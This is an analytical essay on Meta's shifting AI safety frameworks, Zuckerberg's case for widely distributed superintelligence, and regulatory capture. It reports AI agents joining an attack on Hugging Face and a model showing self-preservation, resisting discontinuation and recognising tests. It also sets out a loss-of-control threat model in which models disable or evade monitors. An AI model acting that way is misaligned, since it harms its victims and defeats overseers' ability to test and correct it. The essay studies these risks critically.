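If an attacker can try 1,000 systems, each secure with probability 0.99, the attacker is almost certain to find at least one open and will find ten on average. If each system is secure with probability 0.999999, the chance of finding at least one open falls to about 0.1%.

So AI could make the average system much safer without stopping a patient attacker. Raising the probability that each system is secure from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the expected number of vulnerable systems from 100 to 10, but the attacker still gets in somewhere nearly every time. Zuckerberg is counting on AI to make most of the world's code verifiably secure. By this calculation, securing most of it would fall far short, at least for systems where a single breach would be a disaster.

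Real systems aren't independent, because many organisations run the same software. If all 1,000 relied on one program with a 1% chance of containing a hole, the attacker would fail 99% of the time and get into everything the other 1%. Shared software makes a fix easier to spread, but it also lets a single hole expose every organisation that uses it.

Speed matters as much as quality. Suppose that a new model can find a hole in all 1,000 systems, and that defenders close half of the remaining holes every week. They would reach the 0.1% level after about 10 halvings, which would take 10 weeks, or 10 months if each halving took a month. AISI puts the lag between closed and open models at four to seven months. Weekly defenders with immediate access to the closed model would therefore finish before attackers could download something as good, while monthly defenders would finish three to six months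 too late. If the developer published the weights on the first day, attackers could exploit the remaining holes throughout the 10 weeks or 10 months.

The danger arises during this process, but Zuckerberg's thought experiment describes its end, when everyone has the technology and has finished using it to repair things.

### Would the agents keep each other in check?

In his Platformer column *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Casey Newton objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who has power over AI instead of whether anyone can control it. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, agrees that concentrated AI power is terrifying. But he finds no explanation in Zuckerberg's essay of how wide distribution would deal with a harm that people can't learn from and correct, such as an engineered pandemic. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute goes further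 and wants governments to arrange a pause and steer developers towards tools that people can control, Chan and Ortutay report.

Zuckerberg expects large numbers of agents, working for different people and trained by different labs, to watch and compete with one another, so that no rogue system could dominate. This could work if the agents fail in different ways, but they may all fail at once if most of them run on the same few models. In the Hugging Face breach, most of the agents joined the attack, which is discouraging. But they all came from one company and worked in the same evaluation, so the incident doesn't show how agents with rival owners would behave.

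His second answer is that people won't adopt personal agents they can't trust. If billions of people are using and scrutinising them, he says, developers will have solved alignment, at least to each individual's interests. This answer is much weaker than his first. If an agent did something seriously wrong in one task out of 10 million, somebody who gave it ten tasks a day would wait about 2,700 years, on average, to see it happen, and would reasonably trust it. Among a billion such users it would happen 1,000 times a day, so their combined scrutiny would probably expose the fault if they could recognise it. But no amount of everyday use shows what an agent would do in a situation that hasn't come up yet, such as its first real chance to escape its operators' control.

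### A system that improves itself

Zuckerberg himself raises the hardest case for the balance of power, which is recursive self-improvement. In this process, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do it faster. He suggests such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity. It could then overpower everyone else with a small part of the world's computers.

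The share it would need is easy to work out. If the system has a share s of the world's computing power and uses it k times as efficiently as everyone else, it outweighs all the others combined when

ks > 1 − s, or s > 1/(k + 1).

With k = 100, just under 1% is enough.

Zuckerberg's remedy is for Meta, the other leading labs and the cloud companies to build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while devoting a large majority of it to people's own goals. But suppose that 90% of the computers serve people and 10% run a self-improving system that is 100 times as efficient. Adjusted for efficiency, people would have 90 units of computing and the system would have 1,000, leaving people with about 8% of the total. The remedy works only if the labs quickly pass each efficiency gain on to everybody's agents, so that people keep their 90%.

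He also hopes that several labs might reach this stage at about the same time and check each other, though he doubts that anyone can count on the systems being benevolent. He asks all labs to watch such a system's objectives carefully and to coordinate if it shows signs of harmful behaviour. These precautions are reasonable, but they leave the most important decisions to the owners of a few very large data centres, whom he says nobody should have to trust.

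### Access on Meta's terms

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who share Zuckerberg's goal. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, replied that balancing power among a system's users does not balance power over the system itself. If everyone's agent runs on Meta's computers under Meta's licence, Meta still holds the power. Shimabukuro (2026), in a survey of reactions written with help from Claude, quotes his comparison with "home ownership in a company town". Goertzel also points out that access would not be equal for everyone, since Zuckerberg supports export controls and privileged access for the American government.

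This objection applies best to agents that Meta hosts. A private mode would stop the company from reading a user's messages, but Meta could still change the price or the rules, or alter billions of people's agents with a single update. It can't do this to someone who has downloaded a model's weights, but running a large model takes a lot of computing power. *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) notes that Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's computing power.

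Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, thinks Zuckerberg is right about the importance of open-source AI. But he told Chan and Ortutay that if everybody used systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open. He wants open-source AI to have support from outside the big companies. Mike Masnick also agrees with Zuckerberg about decentralisation but doesn't trust him to deliver it. In Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), Masnick blames Zuckerberg more than anyone for turning an open web into closed social networks, and recalls that Facebook sued a company that had built a service on top of Facebook.

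Zuckerberg's past is relevant to whether he would keep to the plan, because the plan requires people to trust Meta to pass on its gains. It doesn't make his premises false. He concedes that nobody, himself included, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence, so Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for new models and review whether each release meets them. This constrains him on paper, but he describes Meta as founder-controlled, so his own votes largely decide who the directors are.

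### Alternatives to monopoly and free release

Zuckerberg mostly compares two futures, one in which a few institutions keep superintelligence and one in which everybody has it, but there are others. Howard himself proposed regulating how people use AI, requiring them to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure and to undergo safety checks and audits before the riskiest connections. He draws on AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, which recommends that academics, companies and non-profits all take part in building and evaluating the most advanced models, and accepts that open models need guardrails.

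Howard thinks stricter control would be intolerable as well as unwise. He argued that volunteers could train a powerful model together on their home computers, so a government enforcing limits on training would have to watch every computer in the world. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that governments already regulate the factories that make the sedative Xanax, and hardly anyone else notices. It says AI chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them.

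Technological trends mostly favour that reply. AI systems are getting larger and moving into bigger data centres, as Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) observes, and a government can inspect a few enormous buildings without monitoring people at home. But the same trend supports Howard and Zuckerberg's underlying worry. Amodei once described advanced AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center", and Windows on Theory raises the question of who would rule that country.

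Amodei has also written about the danger of concentrated power. According to Platformer, his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes nightmare scenarios in which people lose control of AI, and others in which an autocrat seizes power over it. His July post called for mandatory safety tests and gave priority to keeping powerful chips away from authoritarian governments and stopping rivals from copying models on an industrial scale, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg slams OpenAI- Anthropic over 'centralisation' of AI power*. But the controls on chips and copying would restrain foreign governments and competitors. The safety tests would apply to Anthropic as well, though a company could pass them all and still become far too powerful.

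The danger Zuckerberg rates highest is a lab that keeps its best model private and uses it to build the next one. Delaying a public release for safety does nothing to prevent this and may even widen the lab's lead. Publishing the weights would reduce the lead but would also give the model to attackers. Outside inspection of the models that labs use internally would be less drastic, and Zuckerberg comes close to proposing it when he asks labs to share unfinished models with the government for use and review. His version would let officials see the models long before the public does, but it would also give one government first use of every leading American model.

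## How Meta's position changed between 2023 and 2026

In his August essay, Zuckerberg accepted dangers that Meta's chief AI scientist had spent years dismissing. In June 2023 LeCun, who then held that post, called the fear of a runaway superintelligence preposterous. Meta's leaders had not signed the one-sentence statement on extinction published two weeks earlier. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of Llama 2, its next language model. A year later Zuckerberg argued in an open letter that open-source AI would be safer than the alternatives.

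But company policy never reflected only LeCun's view. In May 2024, two months before that letter, Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to identify thresholds of "intolerable risk" and to be open about them.

### The first limits on release

Meta kept the promise in February 2025 by publishing its Frontier AI Framework. To a critic, Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* (2025), it was a "refreshing concession" that some models may be too dangerous to release, though not one that Meta had made entirely by choice. Meta (2025) listed six catastrophic outcomes that a model might make possible:

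- an automated break-in at a company with the best available defences
- automated discovery and use of serious holes in popular software before defenders can fix them
- fraud on a scale that does widespread economic damage
- the spread of known, medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with little or moderate skill
- the spread of high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known ones, to highly skilled groups
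- the development of new high-impact biological weapons by such groups

Each outcome had to meet four conditions. Meta had to be able to trace and simulate a path to it, the harm had to be devastating, existing tools had to be unable to produce it at that scale or cost, and the damage had to be immediate or beyond repair.

For each outcome, Meta described "threat scenarios", the steps essential to causing it, and then sorted models by how much they would help someone carry out a scenario. A model at the critical level would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta would stop developing it if it couldn't reduce the risk. A model at the high level would give significant help but would not make the scenario possible by itself. Meta would not release such a model, and would limit access to a core research team while it worked on safeguards. Meta would release models at the moderate level. It did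 not define "significant" numerically because it thought the science of testing was too immature, and it left the final judgement to senior managers.

The word "uniquely" made the top level very hard to reach, because Meta defined it to mean that the scenario would not happen without that particular model. If a rival had already published a model that could run the same attack, Meta's model could hardly meet that definition. The high level had a similar weakness. Meta proposed to measure a model's help against what people could do with textbooks, the internet and existing AI models, and that baseline would rise with each release.

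A model rated critical might not keep that rating. Meta would pause and check whether some other obstacle still stood between an attacker and the catastrophe. If one did, Meta would add it to the framework as a further scenario, and could then lower the model's rating to high. That's sensible when a model has mastered one step out of many, but it also means Meta could redraw its limit after seeing which model had crossed it.

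The list does not include loss of control, and deception by a model appears only as something that might spoil a test result. So in early 2025 Meta officially accepted that misuse could be catastrophic but took no position on whether a system might escape its operators.

### "Careful about what we choose to open source"

In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI systems, and put Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang at the centre of its AI effort, according to Lichtenberg's *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (2026). On 30 July Zuckerberg set out the new direction in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* letter. He wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, slowly so far, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He added that it would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose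 to open source".

He didn't name the concerns. The sentence added little to Meta's rules on publishing weights, because the February framework already barred the company from releasing a high-risk model. The letter matters more because Meta's chief executive was now telling the public that superintelligence was within reach. LeCun, who still worked at Meta, thought that language models would not lead to it.

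The letter also described a way to give everyone AI without releasing the weights. Zuckerberg imagined a personal superintelligence that would know its user well and work through devices such as glasses. Meta could run it on its own computers and offer it as a service. Zuckerberg still promised to share the benefits "as broadly as possible", but Meta could do that while remaining the only one able to change the model.

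LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build world models at his own company, so he no longer speaks as a Meta executive when he dismisses the risk of extinction. He has not softened his position, and told Forlini in October 2026 that he had "zero concerns" about extinction.

### Why Muse Spark stayed closed

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without publishing its weights. Wang told Bloomberg that the model "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, "particularly around bio risk". He was explaining a decision about one model, but Telecom Live reprinted the remark under the headline *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*, which presents it as an admission that Meta's old policy failed.

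On the day of the launch, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a successor to the 2025 framework. The names of the measures in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* are noticeably softer:

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate | Release | Deploy |

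The old and new rules differ less in practice than they appear to in the table. The old rules also let Meta reduce a model's risk with safeguards and then release it. Under the new rules, Meta still can't deploy a model, or at the critical level develop it further, until it has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they work. But "stop" is a much clearer instruction than "develop with mitigations", particularly for an employee who wants to object.

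The new framework is stricter in one respect. Meta now asks whether an outcome would be possible with existing tools other than general-purpose AI, so a rival's model can no longer be part of the baseline. This removes much of the weakness in the 2025 version. To reach the high risk level, a model only has to "substantially contribute" to a scenario.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, gives the test results behind Wang's explanation. Before adding safeguards, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would materially help someone attempting a chemical or biological attack, so it rated the model high risk as a precaution. Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and set up monitoring for persistent misuse, after which it rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower". The deployed system refused 98% of requests on BioTIER, a test of dangerous biological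 questions.

Most of those protections depend on Meta running the model. The framework's example of acceptable performance on BioTIER is safe responses to at least 80% of ordinary requests and at least 40% of requests disguised by typical attacks. A model that met this standard could still comply with 60% of the disguised requests. If attempts were independent, at least one of two would then succeed 84% of the time. Meta can partly make up for this by detecting and banning people who keep trying, but not once they have the weights. The framework also requires tests for an open release to account for users who retrain the model. Keeping Muse Spark closed was therefore a coherent response to the biology results.

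The results also contain some awkward evidence for anyone who thinks the decision made people much safer. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on the "bottlenecks" that hold back an attacker. The best of the three did about as well:

| Test | Muse Spark | Best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 |

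Muse Spark's extra help with biology might have looked small under the 2025 definition, which compared a model with the AI people already had. Meta withheld the model partly because of a biological risk that an open model already posed to a similar degree in Meta's own tests. However, three test scores aren't enough to determine how dangerous either model is, and Muse Spark scored higher on chemistry.

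### Loss of control enters the rules

The April framework added loss of control to the two dangers in the 2025 version. Meta defines it as people losing the power to steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that can have a significant effect on the world, with no practical way of getting it back. It doesn't try to predict every disaster that might follow. Instead it looks for the failure of two kinds of control that developers have now:

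1. They can test a model before deploying it. This would fail if AI research sped up so much that new abilities appeared faster than Meta could test for them, or if models behaved differently in tests than in use.
2. They can monitor a model while it runs. This would fail if a model disabled its monitors or learned to evade them.

Russell's hypothetical coffee robot disables its off switch so that it can complete its task. LeCun, then at Meta, told Russell that such behaviour mattered only in a fantasy world. Meta now describes a model that disables its monitors for the same reason, "to accomplish its objectives", and tests its products for the abilities a model would need to do this.

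Meta rated Muse Spark "moderate or lower" for loss of control, mostly because the model's abilities were limited. It struggled to pursue a hidden goal without doing its main task worse, and its research skills were too limited to speed up AI development beyond Meta's ability to evaluate it. In controlled tests, however, it showed some tendency to preserve itself and resist being discontinued. On a test called Agentic Misalignment it scored 47.7, close to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 51.4, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Because the rating depends on the model's limited abilities, it has to be checked again for every stronger model. In July Meta released an update, Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta (2026) again rated high risk before safeguards and "moderate or lower" for loss of control.

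Tests are less informative if a model can detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had previously examined. Meta investigated and found that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities or the decision to launch. It also conceded that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out. Meta was more confident in its announcement, writing that its evaluations "confirm" the model lacked the autonomy to pose such risks.

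Wang, the chief AI officer, is largely responsible for these judgements. He and the director of alignment and risk assign a model's risk level, and either can approve its deployment. The director reports to Wang, who also leads the effort to build the models.

### Some weights return

Meta resumed publishing weights about four months after it launched Muse Spark. It released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer on 10 August, the day of Zuckerberg's essay, Hindustan Times reported. In October it unveiled Muse Spark Open, whose weights are also available. These may not be the same weights Meta withheld in April, because Meta could have retrained the model or removed some of its abilities.

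Meta credited some of Muse Spark's caution to filtering, which means removing hazardous material from the training data. It is easier for a user who downloads a model to undo its training to refuse than to teach it biology it never learned. If Meta relied on filtering for Muse Spark Open, it could plausibly have published the model without abandoning its reasons for caution in April. The framework requires a preparedness report for every frontier model, open or closed, so Meta has committed itself to explaining the decision.

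On 9 November Meta launched Muse Ember as a paid service. By the end of 2026 the company was publishing some models and selling access to others, so its policy was neither fully open nor fully closed.

### Wang's warning

Wang went well beyond the framework on 22 November, two days after Anthropic's mathematician announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote on X, in a post that TheWrap quotes at length. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* sets out his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

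1. The technical problems of making AI more capable are probably solved. What remains is specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation.
2. AI research is far less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so models will automate it.
3. Models will then improve themselves in ways that are clearly superhuman.
4. It is "hard to imagine" that people could keep control of such a process if nothing constrained it.

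The second step is the weakest. One problem can be intellectually easier than another and still take longer to solve because it requires experiments, and Wang lists experimentation among the remaining gaps. If a training run takes a month, even a brilliant researcher has to wait a month for the result. The fourth step is conditional. Wang did not say that people will lose control or how likely that is, and he called a good outcome possible if the industry left its "default path".

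He also criticised people in the industry who think that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to build it safely. That is a fairly radical position for the head of a superintelligence lab, since it implies that companies could choose not to build some systems. But Expansión notes that he proposed no specific changes, and The Free Press Journal notes that he didn't say whether Meta was on the default path too. Hours earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had been more specific, proposing common limits on development tied to how well researchers can understand and supervise their models.

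The post drew more than 8 million views in half a day and anger from both American parties. Jon Favreau, Barack Obama's former chief speechwriter, wanted elected officials to stop the labs from handing control to machines. Megyn Kelly, a conservative commentator, asked how many more warnings it would take. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence. Others asked why Wang was racing to build what he warned about. Zuckerberg had asked rival labs much the same question in August, saying he did not understand why people with such dark expectations "would rush to build that future".

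Wang replied that he was saying "this path is not inevitable", and defended Meta's record. He cited a delay of several months to the launch of Muse, Meta's part in the voluntary accord that the leading developers signed in September, and Zuckerberg's call for every lab to devote most of its computing to customers rather than to self-improvement. The delay is the strongest evidence of the three, because Meta lost time in a race. The call about computing is weaker than it sounds, because a lab could follow it and still spend heavily on self-improvement. Lichtenberg reports that Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, largely on AI infrastructure, and a tenth of that would be about $14 billion.

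Neither Lichtenberg nor Giella reports any response from Zuckerberg. LeCun posted the same day that a superintelligence that couldn't drive was a strange one, but El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) shows that he was answering Elon Musk. His objection does apply to Wang's first step. Wang could say that driving requires specialised know-how, but LeCun sees AI systems' failure to master it as a sign that they lack something basic to intelligence.

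| Speaker and date | Are systems near human level? | Is misuse serious? | Is loss of control possible? | What should be done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, at Meta, June 2023 | No | Did not address it | "Preposterous" as a sudden escape | Make systems safe as they develop |
| Meta, February 2025 | No position | Yes, in cyber, chemistry and biology | Not covered | Withhold high-risk models |
| Zuckerberg, July 2025 | Superintelligence is "in sight" | Unspecified "safety concerns" | Not addressed | Take care over what to open-source |
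| Meta, April 2026 | Muse Spark can't yet do sustained, creative research | Yes | Yes, but Muse Spark lacks the ability | Deploy only with tested safeguards |
| Zuckerberg, August 2026 | Superintelligence within a few years | Yes | Yes | Give it to everyone and balance power |
| LeCun, after Meta, October to November 2026 | No | Developers can train models to withhold dangerous answers | "Zero concerns" about extinction | Engineer better safeguards |
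| Wang, November 2026 | Superintelligence "is arriving" | Yes, and AI will speed up weapons research | Yes, if self-improvement is unconstrained | Leave the "default path" |

### Evidence, staff or money?

In February 2025, Meta made its first concession by accepting that misuse could be catastrophic. The commitment it had signed in Seoul, along with pressure from the governments and rival labs that took part, is a better explanation than a change in staff. Meta did not bring in Wang until four months later, and LeCun was still its chief AI scientist at the time of the concession.

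The change of staff may well have influenced Meta's decision to include loss of control. Meta added it after LeCun had left, in a framework that Wang oversees, and Wang's November post shows that he takes it seriously. But models had also become far more capable in the meantime, so Meta might have added it even if LeCun had stayed.

Muse Spark is the best support for the view that new evidence changed Meta's position. Meta had said in advance that it would not release a high-risk model, and after testing Muse Spark and placing it in that category, it kept the weights. The support is weaker because Meta did the testing and judging itself and published its stricter baseline only on the day of the launch.

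Meta also had commercial reasons to keep its most capable models closed. When it launched Muse Spark, it claimed that the model matched its previous one, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computing (Fortune, 2026). Meta has rebuilt its methods and is spending well over $100 billion a year, so it has obvious reasons to charge for its best model and not hand it to competitors. This doesn't make the biological risk a pretext, because a company can have two good reasons for the same decision.

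Separating Meta's commercial motives from its safety motives would require a case where the two would lead to different decisions. If Meta rated a model low-risk and still kept it closed, that would suggest a commercial motive. If it withheld weights that it could have sold or used to win over developers, a safety motive would be harder to doubt. The obvious models to check are Muse Ember, which Meta chose to sell, and Muse Spark Open, which it chose to publish. Meta's preparedness reports should show how risky it judged each one before making that choice.

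## Do warnings of catastrophe serve the firms that issue them?

Meta's rivals also make safety arguments that suit their business. LeCun has long said that the labs that warn of catastrophe do so to win rules that would hold back their competitors.

In October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Meta's Yann LeCun told the Financial Times that regulating AI research could lead to regulatory capture under the guise of safety. He blamed a "superiority complex" in leading companies that trust only themselves to develop AI safely, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. He then accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in a post on X of "massive corporate lobbying" and of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry" (Tangermann, *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies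 Are Seizing Control of It*). Andrew Ng has similarly accused some large companies of encouraging fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models.

By 2026 LeCun's main target was Anthropic. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said at VivaTech that companies like it were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal" and compared them to the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire resisting the printing press. In his post of 22 November he applied the Ottoman comparison to Amodei personally, calling his position "a new form of medieval obscurantism", and said Amodei had left OpenAI "because he wasn't going to have control". Amodei says that he and the colleagues who left with him had strong convictions about what larger models would lead to. He also denies ever seeking a ban on open weights.

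The history is more complicated than LeCun suggests. NDTV notes that printers in Aleppo were already using Arabic script in 1706, that the sultan authorised a press in the capital in 1727, and that historians question some accounts of the earlier bans. A bigger problem with the comparison is that a printed book can't do anything by itself. LeCun regards language models as a way to spread knowledge, but companies now sell them as agents that write and run programs.

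### How a rule can help the firms it binds

The Chicago economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation of why a company would ask for regulation of its own products. He argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Economists now associate the idea of "regulatory capture" with him, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase.

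Stigler argued that an industry with political influence would seek rules rather than government money because new firms would arrive to claim a share of the money, whereas a rule can keep them out. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not let in a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. Industries also want the state to hold back substitutes, as butter producers would like it to do with margarine. In LeCun's account, developers of closed models want the state to hold back open models for the same reason.

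One of Stigler's examples suggests how to recognise such a rule. In the early 1930s American railways were losing business to trucks, and every state limited truck weights, which could be a sensible way to protect roads. But Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, while allowing 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Since a truck does the same damage to the road in either case, the railways' interest can explain the difference in limits better than road protection can.

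Stigler's theory has limits. ProMarket criticises him for claiming that regulation benefits the industry "as a rule", and Stigler himself found that politics often gives small firms more influence than their market share would. When the United States rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8%.

A rule can even be profitable for a large firm that has to obey it. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) argued that a large firm gains at once when it raises its rivals' costs, even if they stay in business, whereas in a price war it loses money first and hopes to recover it later. They noted that a mandatory product standard might shut out competitors while being "virtually costless" to the dominant firm.

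Suppose that a safety law obliges every AI developer to spend $5 million a year on tests, audits and paperwork. The middle column shows what share of its revenue each firm would spend, and the last column shows the same law with an exemption for firms earning less than $500 million:

| Annual revenue | Everyone must comply | Exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
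| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $20 million | 25% | 0% |

Without the exemption, the small firm might well close. The large firm would recover its costs by raising prices 0.05% if it kept its customers, and any further increase would be profit. This example illustrates Salop and Scheffman's condition that a rule benefits a large firm if it raises the price the firm can charge by more than it raises the firm's average cost. But if customers can download a comparable model from a foreign developer that the law doesn't reach, the large firm can't raise its prices, and the law only adds to its costs.

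Something like this has happened in other industries. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can meet the cost of proving a medicine safe far more easily than small innovators can, and many small American banks disappeared after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010. Peltzman accepts that such rules may do more good than harm.

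With the exemption, the small AI firm pays nothing and the law no longer gives its large rival an advantage. A computing threshold, which limits the law to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, has a similar effect because small firms can't afford the biggest training runs. But the threshold needs regular revision. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $18 million in five years, and a fixed threshold would begin to apply to much smaller companies.

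Neither threshold addresses LeCun's complaint about open models. If a law required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, Anthropic could comply at almost no cost, but a company that had published its weights could not comply at all, however large it was. Small firms that build their products on another company's open model would suffer too. Such a law is much closer to Salop and Scheffman's mandatory standard than the $5 million of paperwork is. But its safety purpose does explain the specific requirement, because nobody can recall published weights. That distinguishes it from the Texas truck limit. Whether the extra burden is fair depends on how much danger releasing the weights adds.

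People can also support the same rule for different reasons. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) uses the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because they can sell more when the bars are shut. When Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, he expected industry to welcome his efforts to cut costs, but he found that some companies were afraid he would succeed.

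Hinton and Bengio are like the Baptists, since neither has an AI lab to protect from competition. LeCun puts the labs' leaders among the bootleggers, but a person can be both. Amodei could sincerely worry about biological weapons and also run a company that would gain from the rules he recommends.

### Does a motive make the warning false?

LeCun's accusation combines three claims: that the warnings are false, that the people who issue them don't believe them, and that the rules they want would favour their own firms. Any of these could be true without the others. An executive may believe a mistaken forecast or repeat a correct one without believing it, and a rule that favours large companies may still prevent a disaster.

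A motive does affect how much weight a warning deserves. Suppose that a lab's chief executive would warn of catastrophe with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it weren't, because warnings bring attention and useful rules. Hearing the warning should then multiply the odds that the danger is real by

0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5.

Someone who initially put the probability of danger at 10% would raise it to about 14%. If a disinterested expert had a 90% chance of warning when the danger was real and a 10% chance when it wasn't, the expert's warning should raise the same person's estimate from 10% to 50%.

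The more a lab would gain from a false alarm, the less a listener can learn from its warning. That incentive can mean the warning is no evidence of danger, but it gives no reason to treat the warning as evidence of safety. People who distrust the labs completely should therefore ignore what their leaders say about danger and rely on other evidence, such as government tests of what models can do.

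LeCun's reassurances deserve similar skepticism, since he has a stake in AMI Labs and promotes Project Tapestry, a plan to train an open model jointly with partners around the world. But there is some evidence that he means what he says about openness. According to French Tech Journal, Meta's leaders argued every week over whether to publish Llama 2, and LeCun says he pressed for release before Zuckerberg had decided. He has continued to argue for openness since leaving Meta.

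### Do the labs' leaders believe it?

In 2015, some months before OpenAI was founded, Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to Platformer. He had no product to protect from competitors at the time, but he may have had another motive. OpenAI presented itself as a safer way to build AI, so fear of unsafe AI was part of the case for funding it or working there.

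Amodei was also publicly cautious before Anthropic existed. LeCun traces the "hyping" to GPT-2, which came out two years before the company was founded, when OpenAI wasn't yet selling access to its language models. Amodei may have exaggerated the danger of GPT-2, but he can't have done it to protect Anthropic's market.

The two men's later statements are harder to interpret. In late 2023 Altman said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct". His 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* named only one specific downside of AI, changes to the labour market. He may have changed his mind, found alarm awkward with investors and customers, or never been as worried as he sounded. Amodei also published an optimistic essay in 2024, but he returned to the dangers at length in January 2026, when Anthropic was well established and had less need of the attention.

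Most leaders of the largest technology companies played down the danger while the labs were warning of it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, told the New Yorker that AI works no differently from a microwave.

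If frightening the public were good for the AI business in general, these men would have had good reason to join in. Their statements are good evidence against the popular theory that the technology industry as a whole invented the fear of extinction, but weaker evidence against LeCun's accusation, which is aimed at three particular labs. Nvidia wants as many customers as possible to train large models, so strict licensing would hurt it, though a leading lab might welcome it.

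Decisions that set back a firm's own business are better evidence of sincerity than essays are. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of Astra and paused internal work with it that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Its agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, so it also had a reputation to repair. But these measures held back OpenAI itself, which is the opposite of what a firm trying to raise its rivals' costs would do. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July likewise asked the government to find ways to slow their own employers down.

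Most of the concern is probably genuine, though the case is stronger for Amodei than for Altman. Genuine concern refutes only one of LeCun's three claims.

### Which way the lobbying pushes

In May 2023 Altman called for the licensing of advanced AI. Licensing is the most direct form of the control over entry that Stigler described, so LeCun and Ng had reasonable grounds for suspicion. But OpenAI also tried to soften the EU's AI Act. If it had wanted heavy regulation to drive out its competitors, it should have welcomed a demanding law.

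One explanation that fits both is that large firms like rules that match what they already do. A former congressional staffer suggested this to Wei, Ezell and colleagues for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). If the law copies a firm's existing practices, the firm avoids new spending and its competitors have to catch up. Several experts worried in particular about voluntary schemes, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because these schemes can set the agenda for later laws.

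In early 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed American and European experts on AI policy in 17 sessions. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The researchers define a policy as captured if it harms the public interest and resulted from industry influence. By that definition, capture can lead to a law that is too weak or to no law at all. Most interviewees feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed firms using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that this was happening.

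The first doubter said that AI companies had little to protect from competitors because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. That reason no longer holds. The second said that regulatory barriers hardly matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", because the cost of training already keeps small firms out. This is still a good point about training the most advanced models, but it is less convincing for firms that can adapt open models at a tiny fraction of the price.

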